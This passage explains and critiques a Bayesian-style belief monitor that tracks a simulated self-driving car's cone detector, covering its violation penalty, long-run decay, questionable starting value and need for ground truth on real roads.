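Without the penalty, the two violations would hardly affect an opinion based on 2,440 cones. If the penalty moves 17% of the belief, belief falls immediately from 0.96 to about 0.80. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose the penalty because they wanted a prompt warning more than an exact statistical estimate.

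The simulated trial showed the intended behaviour. When the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, belief dropped and then recovered slowly. In a segment without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it provided few observations. The trial didn't test whether the warnings came early enough to prevent a crash, or whether acting on them would have made the car safer.

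Over longer periods, the rule could make the belief value misleading. As observations accumulate, each good frame adds less to the belief, but the penalty for a violation stays the same. Suppose the detector processes ten frames a second, one frame in 1,000 is a violation, and the penalty equals the disbelief from the ten frames. Belief in the detector would then fall from 0.96 to about 0.1 within three hours. The belief value may therefore work as a short-term alarm, but not as a long-term estimate of reliability. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop persists, which would prevent overreactions to brief dips but wouldn't stop this decline.

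The starting belief of 0.956 is also a problem because it is roughly the share of cones detected, and whether that share is good enough depends on the requirement. If the cones were independent, the same data would make it about 93% probable that the detector finds at least 95% of cones, but only 18% probable that it finds at least 96%. The update also mixes cones with frames, and it counts a frame as a success even if the detector misses four of ten cones. The method treats successive groups of ten frames as independent, although they show nearly the same scene.

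The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, so the monitor could detect what the detector had missed. On a real road, the monitor would also need another way to do this. A car could compare its camera data with its lidar data, or check whether an object that appears at 20 metres should have been visible at 40. But if every sensor misses the woman between the vans until she steps out, the monitor would record good frames until then, and belief in the detector would rise.
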